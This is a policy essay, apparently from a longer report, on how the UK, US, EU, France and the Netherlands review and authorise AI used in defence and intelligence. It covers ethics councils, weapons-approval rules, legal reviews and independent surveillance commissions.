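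An independent reviewer might catch an optimistic rating, but independent ethics assurance is something large projects "should" have, not a requirement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* describe the ministry's toolkit as beginning with a quick triage and designed to match the approval levels. Outsiders cannot check the method because the toolkit is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on a training site developed with the ministry's research laboratory.

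JSP 936 also does not require every team to comply immediately. Its cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will. This is reasonable when software is old or guidance is unfinished, but it becomes an excuse for not complying if the plan has no deadline.

Each defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that all its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. When a tool passes from developers to users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Every year the organisation's executive board must send the second permanent secretary a statement backed by evidence that an auditor could check. By October 2025, 17 organisations had named an officer, including the Army, the Royal Navy and AWE, which makes Britain's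 nuclear warheads.

The officers' responsibility is narrower than their title suggests. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of their first statements, describes their role as "strategic and facilitative" and explains that they do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for deploying them. If the targeting tool led to a strike on a family home, investigators could ask the Army's officer whether a proper process existed, but would have to ask somebody else whether the tool worked. Having an officer still helps with the problem of many hands, because at least one named person must answer for the process. The summary mentions no consequences for an officer whose organisation neglects that process.

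The ministry describes the work as being at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. All the statements identified a shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge. Organisations also reported a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms. Consistency matters for the Army's ASGARD programme, for which 26 suppliers are to provide AI decision support under a £900 million purchasing framework, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). If terms vary, the Army could have the right to inspect one company's model but not another's.

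The summary concludes that governance "matches the level of AI activity", which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of governance staff. Readers cannot check the claim because the ministry gives no figures for how many systems it has, how teams rated them, or how many projects officers delayed, changed or halted. The ministry promises to act on "the report's recommendations" but does not list any. The officers reported on their own organisations, and the ministry summarised the results. The Pentagon may look worse than Britain partly because an outside auditor counted its unfinished work and empty posts.

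The ministry has made some progress since then. In 2026 its Defence AI Centre published a handbook for AI teams, which Whittaker describes for suppliers in *AI and Defence*. It includes templates for model cards, which are short records of a model's purpose, performance and known limitations, and for system cards, which cover the larger system around the model. Both would be very useful to an investigator after a bad strike, if the team had kept them up to date. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

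Pressure to move faster is growing in Britain too. In June 2026 the defence secretary and other senior leaders sent all defence staff a letter about adopting AI faster than adversaries, titled *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). A team under this pressure has an incentive to judge its safeguards optimistically, because a lower risk rating means fewer people have to approve the project.

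### Does review slow fielding down?

Hegseth argues that the Pentagon's committees take months or years while its rivals do not wait. There is good evidence that military buying is slow. Goussac and Boulanin cite the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. The defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told British MPs that AI products take weeks or months, and fighting in Ukraine has shown that an enemy can cancel out a new technical advantage within months. The mismatch in speed is real, though both companies would profit from faster buying. But none of this evidence shows how much of the delay comes from ethical review rather than from budgets, contracts and security checks.

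Review has costs. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* record the statement that "Responsible AI is not free" and say that budgets must cover training, skills and technical assurance.

British officials nevertheless argue that their policy speeds up adoption, because suppliers who know the rules can design for them from the start and officers are more likely to use a tool they know has been tested. This explanation is plausible. The ministry's 2025 summary says JSP 936 has helped industry understand what the ministry wants and let teams proceed with more confidence, but the ministry is praising its own policy and gives no dates or comparisons.

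GAO also thinks that responsible practice helps the Pentagon adopt AI faster, and its evidence is slightly better. Four components reported problems during the months when the council did not meet, and six of the ten said that sharing tools and good practice would help them apply the tenets. These answers come from the people doing the work, but nobody measured how much time they lost.

Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports the department's claim that its AI use has grown nearly nineteenfold, with adoption still below 50 per cent. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots, and this alone could explain a very large rise from a low base. Greater use of chatbots for tasks such as drafting memos does not show that the army would have received a targeting tool sooner with fewer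 tests.

The Responsible AI Division probably causes little delay. Project managers do not appear to need its permission, and the council's long break seems to have made work harder for some of them. Testing and security approval are more likely to hold a project up, because teams often have to finish them before they can field a system. A committee that meets once a quarter can add nearly three months to a project without finding anything, while a week of tests in snow might reveal that a tool recognises half as many tanks as it does in good weather, as Maven's algorithms reportedly did.

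Delay leads to more deaths if the new tool is better than the method it would replace. Suppose analysts working by hand wrongly identify 10 buildings in every 100. They should get a new tool quickly if it gets only 5 wrong, but should not get it if it gets 20 wrong. The army cannot know whether waiting is dangerous until it tests the tool.

Better records could resolve much of the dispute. For each project, a ministry would need to record when the team asked for a review, how long it waited, how long it spent fixing the problems reviewers found, and whether anyone later had to withdraw the system. The Pentagon has not been collecting this sort of information reliably. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and recommended that all four require officials to gather lessons systematically. All four agreed. Britain could start sooner by adding the dates to its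 officers' annual statements and publishing the totals, without revealing what any system does.

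## Boards whose approval is needed before AI is used

The FBI's AI Ethics Council must approve an AI system before staff can use it, a power that Britain's defence panel lacks. The FBI is one of the few security agencies whose review times are public. The Department of Justice inspector general's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how the council reaches a decision and how long it takes.

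Governments also require prior approval for autonomous weapons, new weapons in general and EU-funded defence projects. Most of the people who decide these cases work for the institution that wants or is funding the system, whereas outside commissioners approve some surveillance.

### How the FBI's council decides

The FBI created the council in November 2021. It has a chair, voting members, non-voting advisers and a coordinator. Suppose agents want software that searches hours of seized video for a suspect's car. Engineers can experiment without going to the council, but once the project reaches the planning stage, the team must submit an intake form covering the software's purpose, benefits, risks and privacy effects, and how the team will monitor it in use.

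Council members then meet the team to discuss the project's ethics and vote on whether to approve it. If a majority approves, the council records the main reasons for its decision and the chief information officer's staff enter the software in the FBI's inventory. A team that cannot show that it meets the ethical requirements must write a new compliance plan or retire the use case.

The council applies principles that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for all US intelligence agencies in 2020. The council also gives teams a "Go Kit" that sets out ethical principles and suggests controls for each one. A team that uses the kit might fix a problem before any council member sees the form, and the records would show only an easy approval.

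At the planning stage there may be no test results, so members may have to judge a monitoring plan before anyone knows how well the software works. The inspector general's account includes no step in which the council reviews the software again once agents are using it.

The council also did not review AI use cases on the FBI's national security systems at first, an FBI official told the auditors. Its early approvals therefore probably included little or no intelligence software. The FBI ended this exemption because it expected the 2024 national security memorandum to require review.

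AI hidden in purchased software can escape review as well. A supplier might add face matching to a video program without telling the FBI. Agents could then use AI without knowing it, and nobody would have filled in a form to have it reviewed. FBI staff said they could be certain what a product contained only if the supplier gave them a software bill of materials (a list of the program's components), and few suppliers do.

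### The queue in 2024

From January 2022 to July 2024, the council approved 20 use cases, taking 40 days on average. Another 17 were still waiting in July 2024, after an average of 173 days and a maximum of 302. The 40-day average understates the council's delays because it leaves out these unfinished cases. Across all 37 cases, the average wait was about 101 days and still rising.

FBI staff attributed the delay to new AI guidance from OMB and others, which led them to pause all but urgent reviews in 2024. The council approved only one use case in the first seven months of that year. The FBI planned to resume reviews in January 2025.

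The pause does not explain all of the delay. One case had waited 302 days in July 2024, so it must have reached the council by early October 2023. By the start of 2024 it had waited about three months, more than twice the average for approved cases. But this is only one case, and its team may have been rewriting a weak plan.

The council approved 19 use cases in 2022 and 2023. At that rate, it would need about 21 months to clear the 17 in the queue, even with no new submissions. But it may have been able to clear them much sooner, because the number of applications, rather than the council's capacity, probably limited how many it approved. The 19 approvals took about 40 days each, or 760 days in total over two years, so the council typically had only about one of these cases pending at a time.

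The inspector general treated the possible backlog as a barrier to adopting AI. This emphasis is unsurprising, since Congress had ordered the audit under a law intended to speed up the use of AI in intelligence agencies. The auditors acknowledged that they had not examined the council's process comprehensively, and none of their five recommendations concerned it. They measured how long reviews took but did not count the projects that teams improved or abandoned because of them.

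The recommendations were mostly about adopting AI and reporting on it to Congress. According to the Department of Justice OIG, four of the five were still open on 31 March 2025, including one to complete the FBI's assessment of where it needs AI.

### The FBI after the pause

The council was evidently still operating after the pause. In June 2025, Biometric Update's *US law enforcement adopts AI with caution amid growing capabilities* reported that every FBI deployment of AI went through a privacy assessment and the council's ethical review.

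The FBI has since approved AI much faster. In August 2026 its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said it had 139 approved use cases, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). If that figure is comparable with the inspector general's, the FBI approved about 119 use cases in 25 months, or nearly five a month, compared with fewer than one a month in 2022 and 2023.

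Reviewers may have adopted a lighter process for low-risk tools, or they may be looking less closely at everything. Noyes's account supports the first explanation. She said the FBI now sorts uses by risk, accepting more risk in some and sending others "back to the drawing board". She also described a review board that handles testing in various environments. It is unclear whether this board is the Ethics Council or a separate body, but testing tools would be an improvement on reviewing a form.

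The record on the riskiest tools is worse. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* reports that the FBI's public inventory, which covers ordinary systems, grew from 19 uses in 2024 to 50 in 2025. Nine of the 50 were "high-impact" tools already in use, for work such as facial recognition. The FBI had not completed OMB's required risk-management steps for any of the nine when the Justice Department published the inventory in January 2026. OMB had given agencies until 3 April to comply and told them to stop using high-impact AI that did not. The Justice Department missed the deadline and had not published an updated inventory by August.

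The nine tools presumably passed the council's review, unless they are older than the council. If they did, the council did not require the risk-management steps to be finished before it approved a tool, and agents could start using the tool before they were complete.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum also rescinded the 2024 memorandum that had prompted the FBI to bring national security systems before the council. The FBI's October 2024 policy separately requires staff to present all AI capabilities to the council, so the requirement may well have survived, although the FBI can change that policy on its own.

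### Approval without follow-up at Homeland Security

If a department approves software on certain conditions, someone has to check that staff follow them. The inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security, which runs US border and immigration enforcement, found serious weaknesses in this kind of checking. The audit made 20 recommendations, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (30 January 2025).

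Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer, taking inventories and setting up working groups. The department had also written an AI strategy, but had no plan for carrying it out.

A conditional approval process let DHS staff use commercial generative AI tools if they took training and signed rules of behaviour. But the department's Privacy Office had no formal way to identify the compliance reviews it needed to do, prioritise them or make sure that staff finished them. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that an internal check in 2024 found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools.

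The civil rights office had not finished its draft framework for assessing AI risks and had no formal process for monitoring systems in use. The inspector general attributed these weaknesses to a lack of resources and recommended that the department provide enough for continuing oversight. In March 2025 the department instead cut most of the civil rights office's staff.

The department also had little evidence for its claim that its AI complied with federal requirements, because there was no formal process for checking the information its agencies reported. The inspector general warned that these gaps increased the risk to people's safety and rights. This finding does not show how many people the department's AI had harmed.

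### Three signatures for an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's strictest approval rule covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The rule is in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

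Approving a weapon twice lets officials demand changes while it is still a design, then review test results before soldiers use it. The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon. It also requires designers to use technology that the relevant staff can understand and audit.

However, everyone who signs works for the department that wants the weapon, so this is civilian control rather than civilian oversight. One of them, the under secretary for research and engineering, also has conflicting duties, because Hegseth assigned that official to set up the Barrier Removal Board.

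The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected
- weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles under human supervision
- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

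Defensive weapons are exempt because a ship's crew, for example, may have only seconds to stop a missile. The limits on those exemptions exclude weapons that choose people as targets. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is much broader, because it requires a person to select the targets but sets no minimum time for the decision.

The hypothetical targeting tool would probably escape the senior review, because a person chooses each target and the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system in its own right. The directive could then cover the tool if the Pentagon changed its definitions.

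Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. This is a sensible rule for software, but the wording, "substantially differ", is open to interpretation, and an army could describe a retrained model as a minor update. The directive also calls for monitoring to identify when a change requires more tests. This would help if someone compared the new results with those the senior officials saw.

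The deputy defense secretary can grant a waiver for an "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and in a war that could cover most new weapons.

These rules may change soon. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered an update, which is now overdue, and required the Pentagon to review the text every year. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger US troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

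Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours updating the directive's definitions over rewriting them completely. Revising them annually could keep them current, but it would also give officials a chance each year to weaken the rules.

Congress could make the review harder to remove by writing it into law. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would do this, and would also require weapons to record how they select targets. If the Senate's text became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive the review, because it can waive only non-statutory rules. The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the House committee's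 version gave the Pentagon more discretion.

### Legal reviews of weapons that keep changing

Lawyers are supposed to review every new weapon, whether or not it is autonomous. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews since 1974.

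Each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 does not require states to set up a permanent review body, include outside members or publish the results. Researchers have found regular review procedures in only a minority of states.

The lawyers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. They can rely on firing tests for an artillery shell because later shells should explode in much the same way. An AI system may recognise vehicles well in open country and badly in a town, so its legality depends more on where and how soldiers use it. Lawyers can approve the system for stated conditions, but commanders then have to keep to those conditions.

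Updates are harder to handle because a supplier can retrain a model every few weeks, and Article 36 does not define how much change makes a weapon new. Lawyers will delay useful repairs if they restart the review after every update, but if they never restart it, their approval will soon apply only to software that nobody is using.

A practical solution would be to agree on measurable limits during the original review. For example, lawyers might approve an autonomous weapon on condition that it mistakes no more than 2 in 100 civilian vehicles for military ones in a standard test. Engineers would repeat the test after each update and send the weapon back to the lawyers if it exceeded the limit. The test would need to change as the fighting changed, or engineers could tune the software to pass an outdated test.

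The targeting tool might not get even one legal review, because an army could argue that software that ranks targets is not a weapon. But "means or method of warfare" is a broader category than "weapon", and if commanders rely on the software's ranking to decide what to bomb, the tool is arguably part of the army's method of fighting. States disagree about what this category includes.

The Pentagon is also speeding up some of these reviews. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth said lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within 10 days of getting the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also barred the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. He had issued a corrected copy of the guidance by 10 November, according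 to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

Ten days is a short time to examine software that decides which flying object to shoot down, especially near civilian aircraft, though it may be plenty for a simple jammer, and troops facing drone attacks have good reason to want a quick answer. Many counter-drone weapons probably fall under the directive's exemptions for supervised defence, so the legal review may be the main check from outside the team that built them.

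A legal review also cannot settle whether a lawful weapon is acceptable. In 1988 US Army lawyers, who were asked only about legality, concluded that using lasers against enemy soldiers would be lawful, even though they could blind people. In 1995 the defense secretary prohibited lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and states agreed on a treaty banning them. The policy changed because governments decided that permitting the weapons was wrong or unwise.

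### Ethics conditions on European defence money

The European Defence Fund makes ethics review part of awarding grants, much as Stanford did with its research grants. It has about €8 billion for joint defence research and development between 2021 and 2027. Companies applying for a grant must assess the ethical issues in their own project. The European Commission then screens the proposals with help from independent experts, including specialists in defence ethics, and sends difficult cases for a fuller assessment.

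The Commission can write ethical conditions into the grant agreement and must reject ethically unacceptable proposals. For the targeting tool, it could require the company to test in snow, record what the commander sees, and show how officers can challenge a recommendation. A company that ignored these conditions would risk losing money, so the experts' advice has more force than the British defence panel's.

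The 2021 regulation also prohibits the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people, although the fund can support defensive countermeasures. The regulation does not define "meaningful". The targeting tool would probably qualify for funding because a commander approves each strike, so experts would have to set conditions to ensure that the commander had enough time and information.

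This system still depends heavily on what applicants disclose, and it covers only development funded by the EU. A government that buys the finished tool decides how its army uses it. Governments can also pay for a rejected weapon from their national budgets, unless their own law or a treaty forbids the weapon.

### Known refusals

There appears to be no public record of any of these bodies refusing an AI system outright. The closest is Noyes's remark about going back to the drawing board at the FBI, but she did not say how many projects had done so or whether any had ended for good. The 2024 audit does not settle the question because it counted approved and pending cases, and a project that its team retired after losing a vote would be in neither total.

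The Pentagon's senior review has an even thinner record. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that no part of the Pentagon had tried to get a weapon approved. It presented this as perhaps the strongest proof that the process was rigorous. Breaking Defense cited a Pentagon statement that no weapon had needed to undergo the review, and pointed out that the deputy secretary could have waived the review for some weapons.

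The lack of applicants might mean that the review deterred people from proposing dangerous weapons, as the ethics board at the second imaginary ministry did. It could equally mean that project teams avoided the review by adding a person who approves each target and then calling the weapon semi-autonomous. Adding that person would be a real improvement if they had time to think, but a formality if the machine produced targets faster than anyone could check them.

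Under the directive, the Pentagon's purchasing rules must require staff to document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. An auditor with clearance could compare those explanations with how crews use the weapon. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the updated process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

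Governments usually keep legal weapons reviews secret too, so the public might never learn of a weapon that lawyers stopped. The European fund's published lists of successful projects do not show whether an unsuccessful one failed on ethical, technical or financial grounds.

Hegseth's counter-drone memo could produce better records of refusals, although its purpose is to reduce delay. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the joint task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. These rules make refusal more trouble than approval, which may lead a cautious official to approve a request. But an inspector could learn from the signed explanations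 what officials rejected and why.

The FBI could provide similar evidence by publishing how many projects its reviewers approved, sent back for changes or ended each year, without describing secret tools. The Justice Department's inspector general could also send the council a mock proposal, as GAO did with medical ethics boards.

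## Independent authorisation and inspection of intelligence agencies

France publishes how often its surveillance overseers object to requests, which neither the FBI nor the Pentagon does for AI. An independent commission, the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR), vets surveillance requests from French intelligence agencies. According to yearly figures in its ten-year retrospective (CNCTR, 2025), it objected to 7,375 of 835,744 requests between 2016 and 2025, or about 0.9 per cent. The low rate proves little on its own about how well the oversight works, as with the two ministries that approved all 40 of their projects.

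France, the Netherlands, Britain and Canada all have judges or commissioners who are independent of the intelligence agencies and have legal powers over them. (The nearest American equivalents, PCLOB and the inspectors general, mostly review programmes that have already begun.) Legislators designed many of these powers for phone taps and cable interception, so it is unclear how well they work on machine learning.

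| Body | Legal basis | When it acts | Technical expertise | Do its decisions bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: CNCTR | Intelligence law of 2015 | Before and after | One of nine members has a technical background | Partly: a court must rule if the prime minister wants to override an objection |
| Netherlands: TIB | Intelligence act of 2017 | Before | One of three members can be a technical expert | Yes |
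| Netherlands: CTIVD | Intelligence act of 2017 | During and after | Technical staff | On complaints, and on some operations since 2024 |
| UK: judicial commissioners | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Before, with inspectors checking afterwards | A panel of outside scientists | Yes |
| Canada: Intelligence Commissioner | Security reform law of 2019 | Before | Staff of a small office | Yes |
| Canada: NSIRA | Security reform law of 2019 | After | Technology directorate | No |

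### What a warrant leaves out

A warrant usually approves a purpose and a source of data. Suppose a judge lets an agency scan traffic on an undersea cable for people who recruit terrorists. The traffic comes from 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to recruiters. Engineers train a model that catches 90 of the recruiters' accounts and wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 others. That makes about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts belong to a recruiter.

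A month later the engineers make the model more sensitive. It now catches 95 recruiters, five more than before, but wrongly flags 5 in every 1,000 other accounts. That is about 50,000 people, 40,000 more than before. The warrant doesn't need to change, because the purpose and the cable are the same.

The judge can miss other changes in the same way. The engineers might retrain the model on newer traffic, or lend a copy to colleagues who are looking for people smugglers. Even if the warrant requires the agency to delete the messages after a year, the model may still retain patterns from them. Phone taps raised these problems to a lesser degree because, although an agency could misuse the recordings, the tap's function would not change.

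An intelligence agency's practice can depart from the rules its overseers approved even without machine learning. In its telephone records programme, the NSA followed different rules for the alert list from those the supervising American judges had approved. Retraining makes such departures easier, since engineers can change how a system behaves without anyone deciding to change the rules.

### How France approves an algorithm

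Authorisation under French law comes unusually close to approval of the software itself. Most surveillance in France targets a particular person or group. The technique known there as "the algorithm" instead scans connection data (who contacted whom, when and how) on telecoms networks, looking for behaviour that might reveal a threat from someone unknown to the agencies. Parliament allowed it as an experiment in 2015 and made it permanent in 2021.

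Only six specialised intelligence agencies can ask for an algorithm, and none of them may run one. A separate service under the prime minister, the Groupement interministériel de contrôle (GIC), does that for them. The current rules are in a law of 16 August 2026, printed in the Journal officiel (2026), the French official gazette. They work as follows:

1. The agency submits the algorithm's design parameters, meaning the criteria it will use to pick out suspicious connections.
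2. All the members of the CNCTR consider the request together and send the prime minister an opinion within 30 days, or 45 if the algorithm will read full web addresses.
3. The prime minister decides. If the CNCTR has objected or has missed the deadline, the GIC cannot start the algorithm until the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has ruled. The government cannot skip this step by pleading urgency.
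4. The GIC runs the algorithm and immediately destroys all data that does not trigger an alert.
5. After an alert, the agency needs a second authorisation, again with an opinion from the CNCTR, before it can learn who the person is. It then has 60 days to use the data.
6. The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the agency must report how many alerts the algorithm produced and analyse how relevant they were.

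The second authorisation is a sensible precaution against a badly built algorithm. If the hypothetical recruiter model began to flag 50,000 people, the agency would have to request their identities, and the commission would see the number of requests before anyone opened a file on them. The figures required at renewal offer similar protection, because a judge who can't read the code can still understand that only 3 of an algorithm's 400 alerts led to anything useful.

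Very few algorithms have gone through this process. The GIC had put eight into service since 2017 and was still running six in May 2026, according to the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a committee of deputies and senators with access to secret material. Two of the eight started in 2025. Each takes about 18 months to design.

The CNCTR takes part in that design work, although no law requires it to. According to Senator Muriel Jourda's *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (2026), the CNCTR told her that it holds repeated discussions with the GIC and the agency to adjust the parameters, and sometimes the modelling. It probably has most influence at this stage, which the count of formal objections would not reflect. But its members then give a supposedly independent opinion on a design they helped to shape, and they may find it awkward to reject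 that design after 18 months of joint work.

There is little public evidence about the algorithms' results. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement examined the parameters of some algorithms and reported that not all had produced the hoped-for results, but thought it too early to draw firm conclusions. It gave no figures for alerts, false alarms or plots uncovered. Jourda chaired the delegation and wrote the Senate opinion, so the delegation's report and the opinion are not independent. Both supported giving the algorithms more data.

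It is also debatable whether these algorithms are AI. Jourda describes them as tools that apply a finite list of instructions based on the agencies' experience. People can write such criteria into an authorisation, but writing in the settings of a neural network would not be useful. The duty to destroy data that triggers no alert would also make it hard to train a network on the traffic, since training requires many examples of ordinary behaviour.

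France's algorithm rules apply to traffic crossing a telecoms network, but not to messages or files that an agency has already collected under a different authorisation, so AI could enter intelligence work more easily there. An agency that used a language model to summarise the contents of a hacked phone would still have to obey the general limits on what it keeps and why, but would not have to submit the model's design to the full commission. This gap matters more each year because agencies ask to collect data from more computers and phones, and people can't read it all. The CNCTR gave 5,715 opinions on such requests in 2024, up from 2,418 in 2020, as encryption made ordinary taps less useful.

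### The ruling of June 2025

In the spring of 2025 the French parliament passed a law against drug trafficking that would have let intelligence agencies use algorithms to look for organised crime. Opponents took it to the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution. On 12 June 2025 the council struck down that provision, along with a rule in force since 2021 that had let the algorithms analyse full web addresses.

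A web address can reveal more than a phone bill, such as which article someone read or what they typed into a search engine. The council objected that the law allowed algorithms to analyse these addresses across everyone's traffic, without limiting which kinds of address the algorithms could use.

According to Jourda, the official commentary on the decision explains that parliament had to set precise limits itself and could not leave the protection to the CNCTR's supervision alone. This reasoning applies well beyond France, because a commission can check whether an agency has followed the rules but has little to check if the rules permit almost anything.

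The CNCTR and the council disagree about whether it is an intrusion for a computer to read something that no person will ever see. The CNCTR has argued that the technique is not mass surveillance, because it does not let agencies learn what large numbers of identifiable people are doing. The council emphasised that machines would analyse data from everyone. Both descriptions are accurate, and French law now treats this automated analysis as an intrusion that needs limits.

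Parliament restored both powers in 2026. An algorithm may now use a full web address only in three cases. The first is when the address leads to material connected with the threat, such as a terrorist group's website. The second is when there are serious reasons to think that people use the page or service in connection with the threat, which can include a search containing telling keywords. The third is when the address has technical features that could reveal the threat, such as the signature of a known type of cyberattack. *LPM : le Conseil constitutionnel valide les dérogations écologiques sans filet* (Social Mag, 2026) reports that the Constitutional Council rejected a challenge to six of the law's articles on 6 August and upheld wider digital surveillance powers.

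The uses beyond terrorism expire on 1 July 2029. Before then the government must report to parliament on how they have worked, and give the intelligence delegation a version that describes the algorithms. The law also requires a report by 1 July 2026, but it took effect after that date.

### When a changed algorithm becomes a new one

French legislators argued at length about how to handle changes to an algorithm after its approval. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house, voted for a clause requiring another full review at renewal if the algorithm's parameters had changed significantly. The Senate's law committee wanted to remove the clause, and the final text, which the Assemblée nationale adopted on 1 July 2026, omits it. Instead, the CNCTR must be told about every modification, can make recommendations, and has seven days to consider a renewal, up from 24 hours.

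Jourda argued that the clause was unnecessary and would cause confusion. Engineers often have to make small updates, for example to a list of suspicious phone numbers. If each new web address in a cyberattack detector required a 45-day review, attackers could move faster than the commission. The CNCTR told her that it and the agencies already sort changes into categories. The agencies only need to notify it of minor changes, while it gives an opinion on larger ones and treats a new purpose, or the first use of web addresses, as a new algorithm.

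This is reasonable for a list of phone numbers, where anybody can see what changed, but it would be harder for a neural network. Retraining might change millions of settings with little effect on the results, or change them slightly and cause the system to flag a whole neighbourhood. The commission would have to sort updates by their measured effect on alerts rather than by what the engineers had changed. The statute does not define a minor change, so the sorting also depends on the commission's practice, and more lenient members could classify more updates as minor without breaking the law.

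If the commission misses its deadline on a first request for a new algorithm, the algorithm has to wait for the court. But for renewals the ordinary rule appears to apply, which treats the opinion as given and lets the prime minister go ahead. An overworked commission could therefore let a changed algorithm through by missing the deadline.

### Dutch approval and inspection

The Netherlands divides oversight between two bodies. Before the two Dutch services can hack a computer or intercept cable traffic in bulk, a minister must authorise it and the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), a three-member review board, must find the authorisation lawful. At least two of the board's members must be experienced judges. If the board finds the authorisation unlawful, it lapses. The Commissie van Toezicht op de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten (CTIVD), the review committee, then inspects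 what the services do. It can enter their buildings, search their systems directly and question staff.

The 2017 act is unusual because it mentions models. It gives the services a duty of care over the quality of their data processing, including the algorithms and models they use, and CTIVD supervises how they carry it out. The act also prohibits taking measures against a person solely because of an automated analysis. But the services need TIB's approval only for some automated analysis, mainly of data from bulk interception, and can run other software on data they already hold without asking the board.

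In a 2022 report, CTIVD examined automated tools that the services used to search open sources, and found that the law did not provide clear enough safeguards for them. When legislators gave the services fairly broad freedom to use public information, they had in mind an analyst looking up one person's social media posts in a web browser. The newer tools could search enormous collections at once, including leaked data and data bought from companies. CTIVD concluded that this could intrude on privacy far more than ordinary browsing, and it recommended new legislation. It could not order the services to stop using the tools on the basis of that report.

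CTIVD's decisions on complaints do bind the intelligence services. In 2022 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained about large datasets the services held, mostly concerning people of no interest to them. The law gave the services at most 18 months to decide which data was relevant and destroy the rest, but they had declared whole datasets relevant in order to keep them. CTIVD ordered them to delete five of the datasets. This was a rare case of an overseer making an intelligence service destroy data, though the services had already been able to search it for years.

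The services complained that TIB was slowing them down. A state-backed hacker can switch rented servers within hours, and each switch could require a new application. A temporary act, which took effect in July 2024 and lasts four years, addressed this for investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes, such as Russia and China. The services can now add a hacker's new server to an existing authorisation without going back to TIB. CTIVD watches the operation as it runs and can order the services to stop and to destroy what they collected. It also took over checks on technical risks in hacking operations and on some automated analysis of intercepted data. Ministers can now appeal against both bodies' decisions to the Council of State.

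Bert Hubert, a software developer who was TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 over the plan, objecting that the board would lose much of the technical scrutiny his post existed to provide. His objection has merit, because an overseer who can stop an operation must first notice that something is wrong, whereas the old rules required the services to ask for approval. But TIB could judge only what the services wrote in an application, and hacking plans change once the hacker is inside, much as AI models change once engineers have real data. A body that is present during the work can follow such changes better, if it has enough people who understand what they are watching.

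### British judges and their scientists

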